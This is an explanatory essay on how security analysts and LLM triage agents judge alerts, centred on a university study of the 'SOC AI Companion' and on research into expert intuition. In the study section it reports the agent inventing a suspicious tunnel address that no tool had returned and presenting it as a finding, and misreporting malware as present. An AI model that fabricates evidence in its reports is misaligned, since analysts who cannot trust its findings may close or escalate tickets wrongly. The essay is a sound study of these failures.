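# Human and AI judgement in security alert triage: how they differ and why they are hard to coordinate

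## Alert triage and the claim that analysts and AI reason differently

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computer systems for attacks and responds to them. Its analysts spend much of their day triaging alerts, which are automatic notices of suspicious activity. Triage means deciding whether the activity is a real threat, how urgent it is and whether to escalate it to a more senior colleague. AI systems built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now do part of this work alongside the analysts.

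Some researchers hold that analysts and AI systems judge alerts so differently that the two are hard to coordinate. The claim is plausible, but it doesn't distinguish between several possible causes of disagreement. An analyst and an AI system may disagree because they reason differently, know different things, or have different goals. The cause matters to anyone who runs a SOC, because connecting another database can close a gap in knowledge but not a difference in reasoning.

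### From detection rule to verdict

*The Augmented Analyst* (Hubbard, 2026) describes SOC work as a sequence of collecting data, detecting threats in it, triaging the alerts, investigating the ones that matter and responding to real threats. Software does most of the collecting and detecting. Servers, laptops and network devices send their logs to a security information and event management system (SIEM), which stores them in searchable form and runs detection rules over them. Each rule describes a pattern that has some association with attacks. When activity matches the pattern, the rule "fires" and produces an alert. Security software on individual machines, known as endpoint software, also produces alerts. In *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), 86 per cent of respondents said that endpoint alerts trigger a response from the SOC, 78 per cent named automated SIEM alerts and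 77 per cent named reports from users.

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a real ticket from the SOC of a large university. In July 2026 a network sensor recorded a computer on the university's network connecting to an outside address made of four common words joined by hyphens, followed by trycloudflare.com. Addresses of this form belong to Cloudflare's tunnel service, which lets people reach a machine inside a private network from the internet. The service has legitimate uses, but attackers also use it to send commands to machines they have broken into, and the ticket names one such group, BlueAlpha. The ticket's writer could not tell whether the traffic was legitimate and asked the SOC to find out.

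A ticket like this goes to a tier-1 analyst, the junior rank that sees alerts first. At the university the analyst works through four kinds of system:

- threat-intelligence services, which show whether anyone has reported the outside address as malicious;
- the SIEM, which shows which internal address communicated with it at the time of the alert;
- a log of address leases, needed because the network lends each device an address only for a while, which turns the internal address into a particular device;
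- a device register, which gives the owner's name.

Each lookup supplies the search term for the next. Banstola and colleagues observed on the job that analysts spend much of a shift copying values between browser tabs and a small fraction of it making judgements.

Other SOCs use different tools but much the same kinds of evidence. Kersten, Beelen and colleagues sort this evidence into four categories in *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert Investigation Process* (2025). Relevance indicators show whether the alert matters for this customer. Additional alerts are earlier instances of the same alert, or others that fired around it. Contextual information describes the internal machine and how it behaves. Attack evidence covers the alleged attack, including any sign that it succeeded.

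The analyst then reaches a verdict of benign, uncertain or malicious. The recommended action, such as blocking an address or isolating a laptop, is separate from the verdict, because a malicious alert may need no action if the firewall has already dropped the traffic. Finally the analyst writes a short report and either closes the ticket or escalates it to tier 2 for deeper investigation.

### False positives and false negatives

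A false positive is a harmless event flagged as a threat, and a false negative is a threat passed as harmless. Both errors can occur when a detection rule is applied, and again when someone triages the alert. During triage, a false negative is the more serious error. Escalating a harmless alert wastes a colleague's time, but closing a real one may let the attack continue unseen. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* that a closed alert may receive no further review.

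"False positive" is a loose term, so two people can file the same event under different verdicts even when they agree on the facts. If a student set up the tunnel at the university for a class project, the detection rule still worked correctly, because there was a tunnel. Tsegai and colleagues call an alert like this a benign trigger. The rule matches a suspicious pattern, but the activity is legitimate in that environment, which only a check of the local circumstances can show. Yang, Chen and colleagues also separate out attack attempts in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (2024). The commercial SOC that Kersten and colleagues studied tells its junior analysts to dismiss failed attempts against internet-facing machines, even though those attempts are hostile.

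Real attacks are also very rare among alerts. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, cite a measurement from one large SOC in which about 0.01 per cent of daily alerts were linked to true attacks. Suppose such a SOC receives 100,000 alerts, ten of them from real attacks, and uses a classifier that catches all ten but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones. About 1,000 of the 1,010 alerts it flags will be harmless. A system that dismissed every alert would be right 99.99 per cent of the time but miss every attack, so overall accuracy is close to useless as a measure of triage, whether by people or software.

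### How a triage agent works

A triage agent is an AI system, usually built on a large language model, that gathers evidence on an alert and proposes a verdict. On its own, the model only reads and produces text. A surrounding program makes it an agent by giving it a list of tools, each with a description of its function and inputs.

With the tunnel ticket, the program would pass the ticket to the model, which would produce a short piece of reasoning (the reputation of the outside address is still unknown) and then a structured request to look up that address with the reputation tool. The program would check the request's format, run the lookup and add the result to the text that the model reads next. The model would then produce more reasoning and another request, perhaps for the internal machine's SIEM records. This would continue until the model produced a report instead of a request or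 reached a limit on the number of steps. Engineers call this pattern ReAct, short for reasoning and acting.

The report contains much the same information as an analyst's report would. *CORTEX* (2025), which describes one such system, specifies a verdict of actionable or non-actionable, a subclass for non-actionable alerts, a brief rationale based on the fetched evidence, and a list of the users, files and addresses involved. The subclasses distinguish benign positives from alerts caused by faults in the rule's logic or data, and one covers undetermined cases.

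Banstola and colleagues built their agent around the same four lookups that the university's analysts make by hand. It can call only a fixed set of read-only functions, so a run that goes wrong wastes an investigation but doesn't damage the network. An analyst still closes every ticket and is responsible for the decision.

The procedure closely resembles the human one by design. It also lets the model choose what to look up and when to stop looking, which a checklist would normally settle.

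### Use and reliability in 2026

Two surveys by the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, indicate how far SOCs have adopted such tools. In the SOC survey of 444 respondents, Crowley found that 79 per cent used AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36 per cent had built them into a defined workflow. The other users used them individually. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026), which covers 536 security and IT professionals, reports that active use of AI in security strategy rose from 50 per cent in 2025 to 78 per cent in 2026, though only 27 per cent described their deployment as mature.

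The share of respondents who saw significant shortcomings when AI detected or responded to threats also rose, from 45 per cent to 63 per cent in a year. When asked how often an AI security tool had led their team in the wrong direction over the past twelve months, 32 per cent said never, 23 per cent said one to five times, and 42 per cent said more than five times.

Trust depended on the task. Forty-nine per cent trusted AI to classify threats without human involvement, 37 per cent to triage and prioritise alerts, 30 per cent to confirm that a threat is real, and 29 per cent to judge unusual behaviour. Bromiley explained this pattern to Help Net Security, in *The best defense against AI attacks*, by describing the tools as "good at structured problems and weak at novel, context-dependent calls".

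That explanation is consistent with the idea that people and AI judge differently, but the survey cannot establish it. The figures record confidence in AI, and few teams measure how well their AI performs. Only 25 per cent track the share of real threats it catches, and 17 per cent formally track its false-positive rate. SOC analysts made up only a tenth of the sample. Every respondent's organisation was already using AI or planning to, so the 78 per cent does not describe organisations in general. The survey's sponsors include Google, Microsoft and several security vendors (SANS Institute, 2026). Trust in context-dependent calls would also be low if the tools reasoned well but lacked the context.

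### The claim and its four premises

*A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) claims that human and AI thinking differ in intuition, contextual judgement and explainability, among other things. According to the paper, these "cognitive asymmetries" make smooth coordination "non-trivial" and create difficulties in "aligning AI behavior with analyst expectations and operational intent". Operational intent here means what the organisation wants its security work to achieve, including which errors and disruptions it will accept. The claim appears near the end, among the limitations. Most of the paper sets out five levels of independence for an AI system, from manual work to full autonomy.

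Mohsin and colleagues give the claim that analysts and AI reason differently only two sentences, and they do not test it. Their case study used an AI assistant called CyberAlly in attack exercises at a simulated port. They report that false positives fell from 70 to 35 per cent and that investigation time fell from three hours to one, but they do not compare how an analyst and CyberAlly reasoned about the same alert. Two of their observations are relevant to the claim but give it little support. Analysts struggled at first with CyberAlly's queries and responses, then adapted by changing how they phrased things. The underlying model also made inaccurate assumptions about security events until the team retrained it on relevant operational data, which looks like missing knowledge rather than a different way of reasoning.

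The three differences in the list are also of different kinds. Intuition concerns how someone reaches a verdict: quickly, by recognising a pattern, without deliberate steps. Contextual judgement means judging an event by what is normal and important in a particular organisation, so it depends heavily on knowledge of that organisation. Explainability concerns whether anyone else can follow how the verdict was reached, which may be difficult with an analyst's hunch too.

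Mohsin and colleagues do not spell out an argument, but their conclusion needs something like these four premises:

1. Analysts and AI systems reach judgements differently.
2. Some of what analysts use is unavailable to the AI system.
3. Coordination needs each side to be able to predict and question the other.
4. The differences prevent this.

"Prevent" is a little strong for premise 4, given that the original wording is only "non-trivial". "Seriously hinder" would do.

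Analysts and AI reach judgements differently, but analysts also differ from one another. Kersten and colleagues asked five junior analysts to think aloud through a total of 400 investigations. The five had similar degrees, the same training and about three months' experience in the same SOC, yet they investigated in different ways, often relying on implicit knowledge or assumptions without considering all the relevant evidence. A SOC can function despite such differences, so if those between an analyst and an AI system are a special obstacle to coordination, they must have some feature that differences between colleagues lack.

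Whether the AI system lacks something the analyst uses is a factual question whose answer differs between SOCs and can change as soon as someone connects a new data source. The claim that teamwork requires prediction and questioning is a general one, and it may not apply to every alert, since an analyst who can check the evidence directly may not need to predict the agent. The argument therefore depends mostly on the last premise. Supporting that premise would require evidence that coordination is hard because of differences in judgement, rather than because of a poor interface, missing logs or missing instructions.

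### Same facts, same goals

From here on, "cognitive asymmetry" refers only to a difference in how an analyst and an AI would reach a judgement even if both had the same information and goals. An information asymmetry is a difference in what they know or can look up. Differences in goals and accountability are a third category, covering which errors each side treats as worse and who answers for them.

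Suppose an analyst closes the tunnel ticket as benign, while the agent marks it uncertain in its draft. The analyst may know how often such tunnels turn out to be harmless on that network, while the agent has no tool that supplies this figure, which would be an information asymmetry. They may instead have different goals, if the agent is instructed to flag anything it cannot rule out and the analyst's manager wants a short queue. Or they may have the same facts and instructions but differ in how they weigh a clean reputation report against a suspicious address. Someone comparing the two verdicts would see the same disagreement in all three cases, but only the last is a cognitive asymmetry.

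One way to test whether analysts and AI reason differently is to give both the same facts and goals and see whether they still disagree. If the disagreement disappears, better data or clearer instructions would have removed it. If it persists, there is at least a case that they reason differently.

An experiment by Tsegai and colleagues shows why nobody can run the test quite so cleanly. They used no analysts, only one model, GPT-4.1 from April 2025, and organised its work in five ways, from a single quick pass to repeated investigation with self-checking. Each version had the same search tools and handled the same 1,247 alerts, of which 225 came from a recorded attack. The best version missed 40.4 per cent of the attack alerts and the worst 70.2 per cent. All five caught the same 32 attack alerts, missed the same 26 and disagreed on the other 167. Evidently, the way an investigation is organised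 can change verdicts a good deal, even when the model and its access to data stay the same.

The versions had access to the same database, but they did not all find the same evidence. Each chose its own searches and usually dismissed the alert when those searches returned nothing. The single-pass and ReAct versions differed widely overall, but on the 120 attack alerts where both had found at least some records, the single-pass version escalated 85 and the ReAct version 79. Much of the gap between them came from what they had found. What an investigator knows depends on how they search, so a difference in reasoning can appear as a difference in information. A fair test has to provide the same evidence rather than only access to the same database.

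In the same experiment, one version of the agent reviewed its own decisions before submitting them. It reversed 95, 79 of them from correct to wrong, and in 74 of the 95 cases it had retrieved no new record. The same model can therefore reach different verdicts on the same facts. A second precaution is to measure how often two analysts, or two runs of the same agent, disagree over the same evidence. Without that baseline, any remaining disagreement between analyst and AI is weak evidence that they reason differently.

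A change in reasoning procedure can also introduce a goal unnoticed. Tsegai and colleagues later built a system in which separate agents propose a verdict, challenge it and rule on it, and it missed only 3.1 per cent of the attack alerts. The system requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than a quick search would give, which builds in a view about which error is worse. It sent 18.4 per cent of all alerts to analysts, against 8.5 to 14.0 per cent for the five earlier versions. The exact percentages may not carry over to other attacks, because they come from one four-day scenario in which 220 of the 225 attack alerts were two kinds of web scanning. Even so, both analysts and AI need to be told in the test how serious a missed attack and a needless escalation are.

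Accountability is harder to equalise than goals. An experimenter can instruct an agent to treat a missed attack as fifty times worse than a wasted hour, but the agent does not sign the report and has no job to lose. Some of what an analyst knows is also hard to give to the agent. If an analyst recognises something odd about a login but cannot say what, the experimenter cannot add it to the agent's file. The two may then disagree because the analyst knows something the agent does not, even if they appear to reason differently.

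## One AI triage assistant in a university security team

A controlled comparison of that kind is hard to run in a working SOC, because the analysts have a queue to clear. Banstola and colleagues ran a looser one at the university where the tunnel ticket arose. They built a triage agent, let analysts use it on live tickets, and compared the agent's drafts with what the analysts filed. The comparison shows clearly where the agent and the analysts disagreed, but it is much weaker evidence of who was right.

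### Building the agent inside the team

Two PhD students joined the SOC as tier-1 analysts for a study lasting about fourteen months. They had the same training as other analysts, worked regular shifts and kept notes on what slowed the work down. Most of their colleagues were also students, working 10 to 20 hours a week. This method, which anthropologists call participant observation, gave the researchers a close view of the job and the trust of the people doing it, but the team studying the agent had also built it and worked beside its users.

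*Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps* (Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, 2026) describes an agent called the SOC AI Companion. Only the researchers used the early version. The later version ran on one machine inside the SOC, so internal addresses and people's names never left the network. It mostly used GLM-4.7-Flash, a small open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Its tools could still only read data. Each draft followed the SOC's reporting conventions, with an assessment, recommendations and supporting evidence.

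The study covers tickets from 29 April to 31 July 2026. The SOC's managers gave access only to analysts with at least six months' experience, who would be more likely to notice errors in a draft. Use was voluntary, and the researchers told analysts to treat the output as support for a decision rather than the decision itself.

Six analysts ran 108 tickets through the Companion. Three of them handled 100 of the tickets (42, 39 and 19), so the percentages below mostly describe those three analysts' habits.

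For each ticket, two researchers independently compared the Companion's transcript with the closing report and coded what had changed. They agreed on more than 99 per cent of decisions. They also calculated a reuse score, which measures how much of the draft's wording survived, regardless of word order. A report written from scratch still scores about 50 per cent because it mentions the same machines and addresses, so a score near that means the analyst discarded the draft.

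### What reached the closing reports

Analysts used all or part of the Companion's text on 98 of the 108 tickets (91 per cent). They kept its verdict on 72 (67 per cent) and its recommended action on 74 (69 per cent). On the other 34, they deleted the proposed action and filed a report without one. Banstola and colleagues found no ticket on which an analyst added an action or made one stronger.

When analysts deleted the action, they typically filed the evidence and analysis almost unchanged and cut the last few sentences. Median reuse was 94.2 per cent on these tickets, compared with 97.2 per cent on tickets where analysts kept the action.

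The table compares the verdicts. A few of its cells follow from the published totals by subtraction.

| Companion's draft verdict | Tickets | Analyst closed as benign | Analyst closed as uncertain | Analyst closed as malicious | Analyst deleted the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 38 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain | 40 | 26 | 12 | 2 | 24 |
| Malicious | 30 | 7 | 1 | 22 | 10 |

Analysts accepted every benign draft. They made the verdict less serious on 34 tickets and more serious on two. An overcautious agent would produce this pattern, but so would analysts who close tickets too readily.

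The deleted actions are also ambiguous. On two of the ten malicious tickets, the analyst agreed that the activity was malicious, but someone had already disabled the user's account or the firewall had already dropped the traffic. The Companion's verdict on those tickets was acceptable, but its advice was out of date. On the uncertain tickets, the analyst may have had different facts from the Companion or a different threshold for asking someone to act, and the ticket records are not detailed enough to tell which.

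### The uncertain drafts and the tunnel tickets

Most of the disagreement came from the 40 drafts that the Companion marked uncertain. Analysts closed 26 of them as benign, and 15 of those came from one detection rule that fires on Cloudflare's default tunnel addresses.

This rule fires so often at a university because a student could easily trigger it by showing a project to a friend. According to Cloudflare's *Quick Tunnels* documentation, one command on a laptop creates a temporary public address for whatever is running on it. The user doesn't need an account, and the address stops working when the program stops.

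The rule also has a good reason behind it. BlueAlpha, the group named in the ticket, works for Russia's Federal Security Service. It has used the same tunnelling service in its attacks on Ukrainian organisations, according to Recorded Future's *BlueAlpha Abuses Cloudflare Tunneling Service for GammaDrop Staging Infrastructure* (2024). BlueAlpha's tunnel addresses have the same form as the student's, so the alert alone isn't enough to tell whether a tunnel belongs to the student or to BlueAlpha.

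The analysts relied on the base rate that tunnels on this network are usually students' own. Banstola and colleagues say this fact "lives in the analyst's head", out of reach of any tool the Companion could call. They attribute the Companion's hedging to this information asymmetry, calling it "a missing prior, not a reasoning failure". Their explanation is convincing as far as it goes, because "uncertain" is a reasonable verdict for someone who has the alert and knows nothing about the university.

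Analysts could have supplied much of the missing information by adding a sentence about student tunnels to the Companion's system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before each investigation. On three tickets, analysts did give the Companion local facts in conversation. One told it that addresses ending in the university's own domain were not malicious.

A sentence of that kind would probably bring the Companion's verdicts closer to the analysts', but it would not make either set of verdicts correct. If tunnels are presumed harmless, an attacker's tunnel is likely to pass as harmless too. The study doesn't report that anyone confirmed the 15 closures with the device owners. Analysts also didn't always treat tunnels as ordinary, and one told the Companion to "change the report to block trycloudflare".

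On all 26 tickets that moved from uncertain to benign, the analyst also deleted the Companion's statement of doubt. Anyone who reads those reports later will see a benign verdict with no sign that the evidence had left the question open.

### Seven outright conflicts

On seven tickets, the Companion drafted a verdict of malicious but the analyst closed the alert as benign. Banstola and colleagues consider one of these a clear error by the Companion and the other six matters of judgement.

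The error began when a Windows computer contacted a public service for looking up one's own IP address. The service was benign, but malware that steals information uses such services to report where a victim is, so the contact triggered a rule. As background, the ticket linked to a page about one known sample of this malware on VirusTotal, a site that collects the results of many security scanners. Nothing connected the sample to this computer. The Companion wrote in its draft that it had found no matching process on the computer, but still reported the malware as though it were present.

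The Companion had the relevant facts in this case but misread them. More data might not have helped, because the confusion came from an extra document included in the ticket for reference.

The early version made a similar mistake. An alert warned of a possible SQL injection, an attack that smuggles database commands into a web request. Relying on the rule's description and VirusTotal's detections, the Companion called it malicious and recommended isolating the university's server. A researcher then told it to check the traffic. The request was for an image whose filename contained "Reverse(1)", which resembles a database command, and the Companion changed its verdict to a likely false positive. The system prompt published with that version already told the model to inspect web payloads and not to rely too heavily on VirusTotal, but that general instruction was evidently not enough without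 the researcher's specific one.

Five of the six judgement calls depended on how much weight to give a source's clean reputation when a rule had flagged its traffic as malicious. In four of them, the traffic came from addresses belonging to large cloud providers (Amazon, Google and Microsoft), and the firewall had already dropped it because its contents matched a known attack signature. The Companion reported the source's clean reputation but still classified the traffic as malicious, while the analyst read the same information and closed the ticket as benign.

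These tickets are the study's closest example of a cognitive asymmetry, since the Companion and the analyst had the same evidence and weighed it differently. But the disagreement over the four with dropped traffic may only reflect loosely defined labels. The Companion may have been recording what the sender was trying to do, while the analyst may have been recording that nothing had happened and nobody needed to act. The study also did not test whether the Companion would reach the same verdicts on a second run.

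The 15 tunnel tickets and the seven conflicts account for 22 of the 36 changed verdicts. Most of the other 14 were also uncertain drafts that analysts closed as benign, and the study gives no specific cause for them. Some could reflect differences in reasoning, or the analysts may just have had local knowledge that the assistant lacked, as with the tunnel tickets.

### Errors that the verdicts don't show

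A draft can reach an acceptable verdict and still contain mistakes. On 12 tickets, the Companion's tools failed to identify a device, a user or the contents of the traffic, and the analyst filled in the missing information by hand. On five, fragments of the Companion's instructions appeared in the draft. Twice it called a tool incorrectly, and both calls failed visibly.

The Companion made a more worrying error on a tunnel ticket. It named a specific suspicious address, in the usual four-word form, that appeared neither in the alert nor in anything its tools had returned. The model had made the address up, and nothing in the draft distinguished it from a real finding. The analyst discovered the problem only by asking where the address had come from.

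Banstola and colleagues take this as a sign that analysts stayed vigilant. One catch is encouraging, and the coders, who had the complete tool results, recorded no other fabrication. But towards the end of the study, one of the heaviest users said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." The analysts were also experienced and were using an unofficial tool at their own risk. The researchers acknowledge that both trust and caution might change if the SOC formally adopted it.

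### Screenshots and the missing baseline

For its first four weeks with the analysts, the Companion reported its lookup results as text. The results were correct, but analysts were unwilling to rely on them, and one insisted on repeating every query by hand. The analysts were used to attaching screenshots of source pages to their reports. On 28 May the researchers added a feature that opened the page behind each lookup and attached a screenshot to the draft.

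When a language model writes that a reputation service flagged an address, the analyst can't tell from the sentence whether the service really did. The screenshot comes from the tool, and the text-only model can't produce one, so the analyst can check the claim at a glance and attach the evidence to the ticket.

Usage rose sharply afterwards. The Companion handled close to none of the SOC's tickets in the first four weeks, but 47.9 per cent in the last four weeks of the usage record, which continued into August. Analysts kept at least some of its screenshots on 95 of the 105 tickets that followed the change. They also added their own on 51 of the 108 tickets, so the automatic screenshots did not cover everything they wanted to show.

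Only three tickets predate the screenshots, even though the Companion had been available for more than four weeks. Analysts probably didn't use it much because, as the researchers noticed at the time, they had to check its reports line by line, which saved them little work. The low number is useful evidence about adoption, but it leaves almost nothing to compare the later drafts with. Median reuse rose from 50.0 to 96.7 per cent, but the first figure is the score of the middle ticket of three, so one different ticket could have changed it a lot.

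Analysts also became more familiar with the Companion and wrote their own instructions for it, the researchers revised the default prompt in July, and analysts' shifts varied from week to week. The screenshots probably helped, given what analysts said about them and how soon usage rose, but the study doesn't establish how much of the rise they caused or whether they made the verdicts better.

A screenshot proves only where evidence came from. With the misread malware reference, the VirusTotal page was genuine but irrelevant to the computer in question.

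### Prompts that analysts wrote themselves

Analysts often reached the same conclusion in different ways. Some looked up every outside address first, while others identified the internal device and stopped checking once they had an innocent explanation for the traffic. They also disagreed about how much raw data to include in a report. The Companion let each analyst save a personal system prompt that set the order of the lookups, when to abandon a line of inquiry and how to lay out the report.

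Median reuse was 98.2 per cent on the 55 tickets that used an analyst's own prompt, 69.8 per cent on the 38 that used the original default prompt, and 94.2 per cent on the remaining 15, which used the researchers' revised default.

The small group of 15 is the most informative because the revision changed only the report's layout, not the investigation procedure or the tools. Analysts still reused nearly as much text as they did with the personal prompts, so much of the benefit may have come from formatting the drafts the way analysts wanted. Banstola and colleagues compare the prompts by how much text analysts kept, not by how often analysts accepted the verdict, so it is unclear whether a personal prompt also made the Companion judge alerts as the analyst who wrote it would.

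The researchers also did not assign the prompts at random. An analyst who writes one is probably keener on the Companion to begin with, and may bring it more suitable tickets. The researchers conclude that analysts trusted the output more as they shaped the Companion's behaviour, but it is just as possible that analysts who already trusted it put more work into shaping it.

Correcting the Companion in conversation had no such association with reuse. Analysts sent it a further message on only 17 tickets, most often to ask for raw evidence or a different format. They discarded the draft text on 24 per cent of those tickets, compared with 7 per cent of the rest, presumably because they wrote back when a draft was already poor. On most tickets they started the investigation, waited, and then used or discarded the draft.

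### How much time it saved

The researchers estimate that the Companion saved its three main users 30 to 50 per cent of their time. The assisted times come from the system's clock, but the manual times are the analysts' own estimates:

| Analyst | Tickets | Median time with the Companion | Analyst's estimate of manual time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | 42 | 9.9 minutes | 10 to 20 minutes |
| A3 | 39 | 7.6 minutes | about 15 minutes, up to an hour if novel |
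| A5 | 19 | 20.6 minutes | 8 minutes if routine, 20 to 30 if complex |

The recorded times include interruptions, so they overstate the work that went into each ticket. But people are poor at estimating how long routine jobs take, and the analysts may have brought the Companion the easier tickets. A5's figures show a time saving only if most of the 19 tickets were complex.

In a small check of the early version, the two researchers handled eight tickets twice each, once by hand and once with the Companion, and timed both. The total fell from about 105 minutes by hand to 68 with the Companion, a saving of roughly a third. The Companion appeared to save 56 per cent when the manual attempt came first but only 4 per cent when the Companion came first, because whoever repeats a ticket already knows the case. On first attempts alone, the average was about 16 minutes by hand and 10 with the Companion,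 but these were different tickets and there were only four of each. The researchers had also built the tool they were timing. A saving of about a third is plausible, but these limitations make the evidence for it thin.

### A small model and no answer key

All of this evidence comes from one university, where students attach their own devices to the network and tunnels are common. Analysts also chose which tickets to give the Companion, and they used some of its draft text on 91 per cent of those tickets. That figure does not show how often they would use the drafts if a manager sent every alert through the same agent.

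The model was weak by the standards of 2026. GLM-4.7-Flash has 31.2 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) but uses only 3 billion of them at each step. In its *Análise de inteligência, desempenho e preço do GLM-4.7-Flash (Reasoning)*, Artificial Analysis, an independent tester of AI models, gives it an estimated 15 points on a general intelligence index. Artificial Analysis scored the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, at 53 on version 4.3 of the index. The 15 points may come from a different version, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is large. A stronger model might well have avoided misreading the malware reference, but it would have known no more about the university's students.

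A larger model doesn't always triage better, either. Tsegai and colleagues ran their own multi-agent system with five open-weight models on the same 300 alerts. They scored each on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a system misses attacks or raises false alarms. Scores ranged from 0.098 to 0.952, and a model with 9 billion parameters scored highest, ahead of others with 70 and 120 billion. The Companion's tendency to hedge may likewise be specific to its model and prompts.

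The most serious limit is that nobody independently established which of the 108 alerts were real attacks. Banstola and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison of verdicts therefore does not measure accuracy. Experienced analysts deserve some credit on their own network, but they also make mistakes, so the Companion was not necessarily wrong when an analyst overruled it. *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that investigate security incidents, cites operational data suggesting that tier-2 analysts typically detect 85 to 90 per cent of real attacks when short of time and information. The university's analysts were one tier lower.

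Closing decisions also reflect a local view of what is worth pursuing. In *REFINE*, Chen, Long and Wang (2026) use such decisions from a large company's SOC to teach a triage agent, treating the decisions as a record of that company's priorities and tolerance for risk rather than as universal ground truth. On this view, the Companion's 67 per cent agreement rate measures how well it matched the practice of six analysts at one university.

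Agreement between the analysts and the Companion is no more reliable a guide than disagreement, because the analysts read the Companion's draft before they decided. If any of the 38 alerts that both called benign was a real attack, nobody could tell from the ticket records. The researchers suggest having independent analysts redo a sample of the tickets without seeing the drafts, but for the tunnels someone would also have to ask the students.

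## Intuition: when fast expert judgement can be trusted

The university's analysts closed 15 tunnel tickets as benign, apparently without asking the devices' owners. They may well have been right, since experienced people can often recognise a familiar situation at a glance. Psychologists have studied for decades when such quick judgements can be trusted. It depends less on how confident people feel than on what they have had a chance to learn on the job.

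### Recognition, guesswork and bias

Herbert Simon, who studied chess players among others, wrote in 1992 that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". In his account, a cue in the situation gives the expert access to information stored in memory, and that information supplies the answer. A chess master sees a good move at once in much the same way as a child recognises a dog, but the master has more patterns to draw on, perhaps 50,000 to 100,000.

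The psychologists Gary Klein and Daniel Kahneman both accept this definition, although they came from opposite sides of an old dispute. Klein studied experts at work and was impressed by their hunches, while Kahneman ran experiments in which people's hunches went wrong. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they expected to disagree about most things but mostly agreed.

A guess, unlike an intuition, has no learned pattern behind it. Over many alerts, a skilled analyst will do better than chance, while one who guesses will not. On a single alert, a guess and an intuition may be impossible to tell apart.

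Bias is a tendency to err in a particular direction. It often arises when someone answers an easier question than the one in front of them. Kahneman and Klein give the example of a bat and a ball that cost $1.10 together, where the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. About half the students at top American universities and about 90 per cent at less selective ones got it wrong. An analyst could make a similar substitution by asking whether a program comes from a reputable company instead of whether it is doing something malicious.

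People cannot tell from the experience itself whether a quick answer came from skill or from a shortcut of this kind. Confidence is a poor guide because it depends largely on how well the evidence fits together rather than on how good it is. Several weak clues that all repeat the same information can be very convincing.

Intuition also differs from tacit knowledge, which is what a person knows but has not stated or cannot fully state. Both intuitive judgements and slow, careful ones may draw on tacit knowledge.

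### Klein's model of recognition-primed decisions

Klein began by studying commanders of firefighting crews, who rarely have time to list their options. The commanders usually considered only one option, although Klein and two colleagues had expected them to compare two at most. *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* reports that commanders compared options side by side in fewer than 12 per cent of cases. In more than 80 per cent, they recognised the situation as a familiar type and went straight to the action that usually suited it.

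Klein called this a recognition-primed decision. It has four steps:

1. The commander notices cues, such as signs that a building may collapse.
2. The cues match a type of situation that the commander knows from experience.
3. Recognising the type brings other knowledge to mind. Tissington (2004), in *Command decisions*, lists four kinds: what to expect next, which goals are plausible, which cues matter and what action is typical.
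4. The commander imagines carrying out that action. If it seems to work, the commander goes ahead. If it has a flaw, the commander changes it, and if the flaw is too serious, considers the next most plausible action.

ShadowBox Training's *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)* (2025) describes the last step as a fast mental simulation rather than a full weighing of pros and cons, and experts sometimes skip it. The model therefore combines intuition with some deliberate thought, since the commander comes up with an action through recognition and then thinks it through.

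An analyst could handle the tunnel ticket in the same way. The cues, a four-word address and a student's laptop, together suggest a class project. If so, the analyst would expect the tunnel to close within hours and the laptop to trigger no other alerts. The typical action is to close the ticket. A second alert from the same laptop would contradict the expectation and give the analyst a reason to look again.

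Fire commanders can test a decision by imagining its result more easily than security analysts can. A commander can picture how the flames will spread if the crew enters by the back door, and will soon find out whether that was right. An analyst who imagines closing a ticket pictures it leaving the queue, which happens whether the network tunnel belonged to a student or an attacker.

Klein's study is better evidence of how commanders decide than of how well they decide. Researchers in this tradition usually identify experts by their reputation among colleagues, since few jobs have scores, as chess does. To tell whether a quick judgement is likely to be correct, one has to look at the conditions in which the person learned to make it.

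### A regular environment and useful feedback

Kahneman and Klein set two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must be regular enough to contain valid cues, meaning signs with a stable relationship to what is happening or will happen next. The person must also have had an adequate opportunity to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

A burning building meets the condition of regularity because there are probably early signs that it will collapse, even if the commander cannot list them. Share prices lack this regularity because any public information that reliably predicted them would already have changed them, so a trader has no such pattern to learn, even over decades.

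An environment can be regular enough for skill to develop even when outcomes are uncertain. Kahneman and Klein count poker and warfare as such environments, although a good poker player still loses many hands. Intuition may therefore still be useful against an opponent who tries to deceive.

Feedback can also be plentiful but misleading. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands in between, so he infected them and his predictions kept coming true. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls environments where people learn the wrong lesson from experience "wicked".

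### How alert triage meets the conditions

Triage is partly regular, because the same detection rules fire repeatedly on the same machines for the same reasons. An analyst who sees an alert type every week can learn what usually surrounds it and will notice when something is different.

Attackers weaken this regularity on purpose. They change their tools when defenders learn to recognise them, and they imitate ordinary activity. BlueAlpha's tunnel addresses look the same as a student's, so an analyst could study the addresses for years without learning to tell them apart. Other activity, such as what the laptop did before the tunnel opened, may provide useful cues, but analysts can learn them only if they examine that activity and later find out which tunnels were hostile.

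An analyst who escalates a harmless alert may get a correction from a tier-2 colleague the same day. But an analyst who closes an alert seldom finds out whether it was a real attack, because usually nothing happens either way. Analysts therefore get much more feedback on needless escalations than on missed attacks, and those who learn from it will probably become too willing to close alerts.

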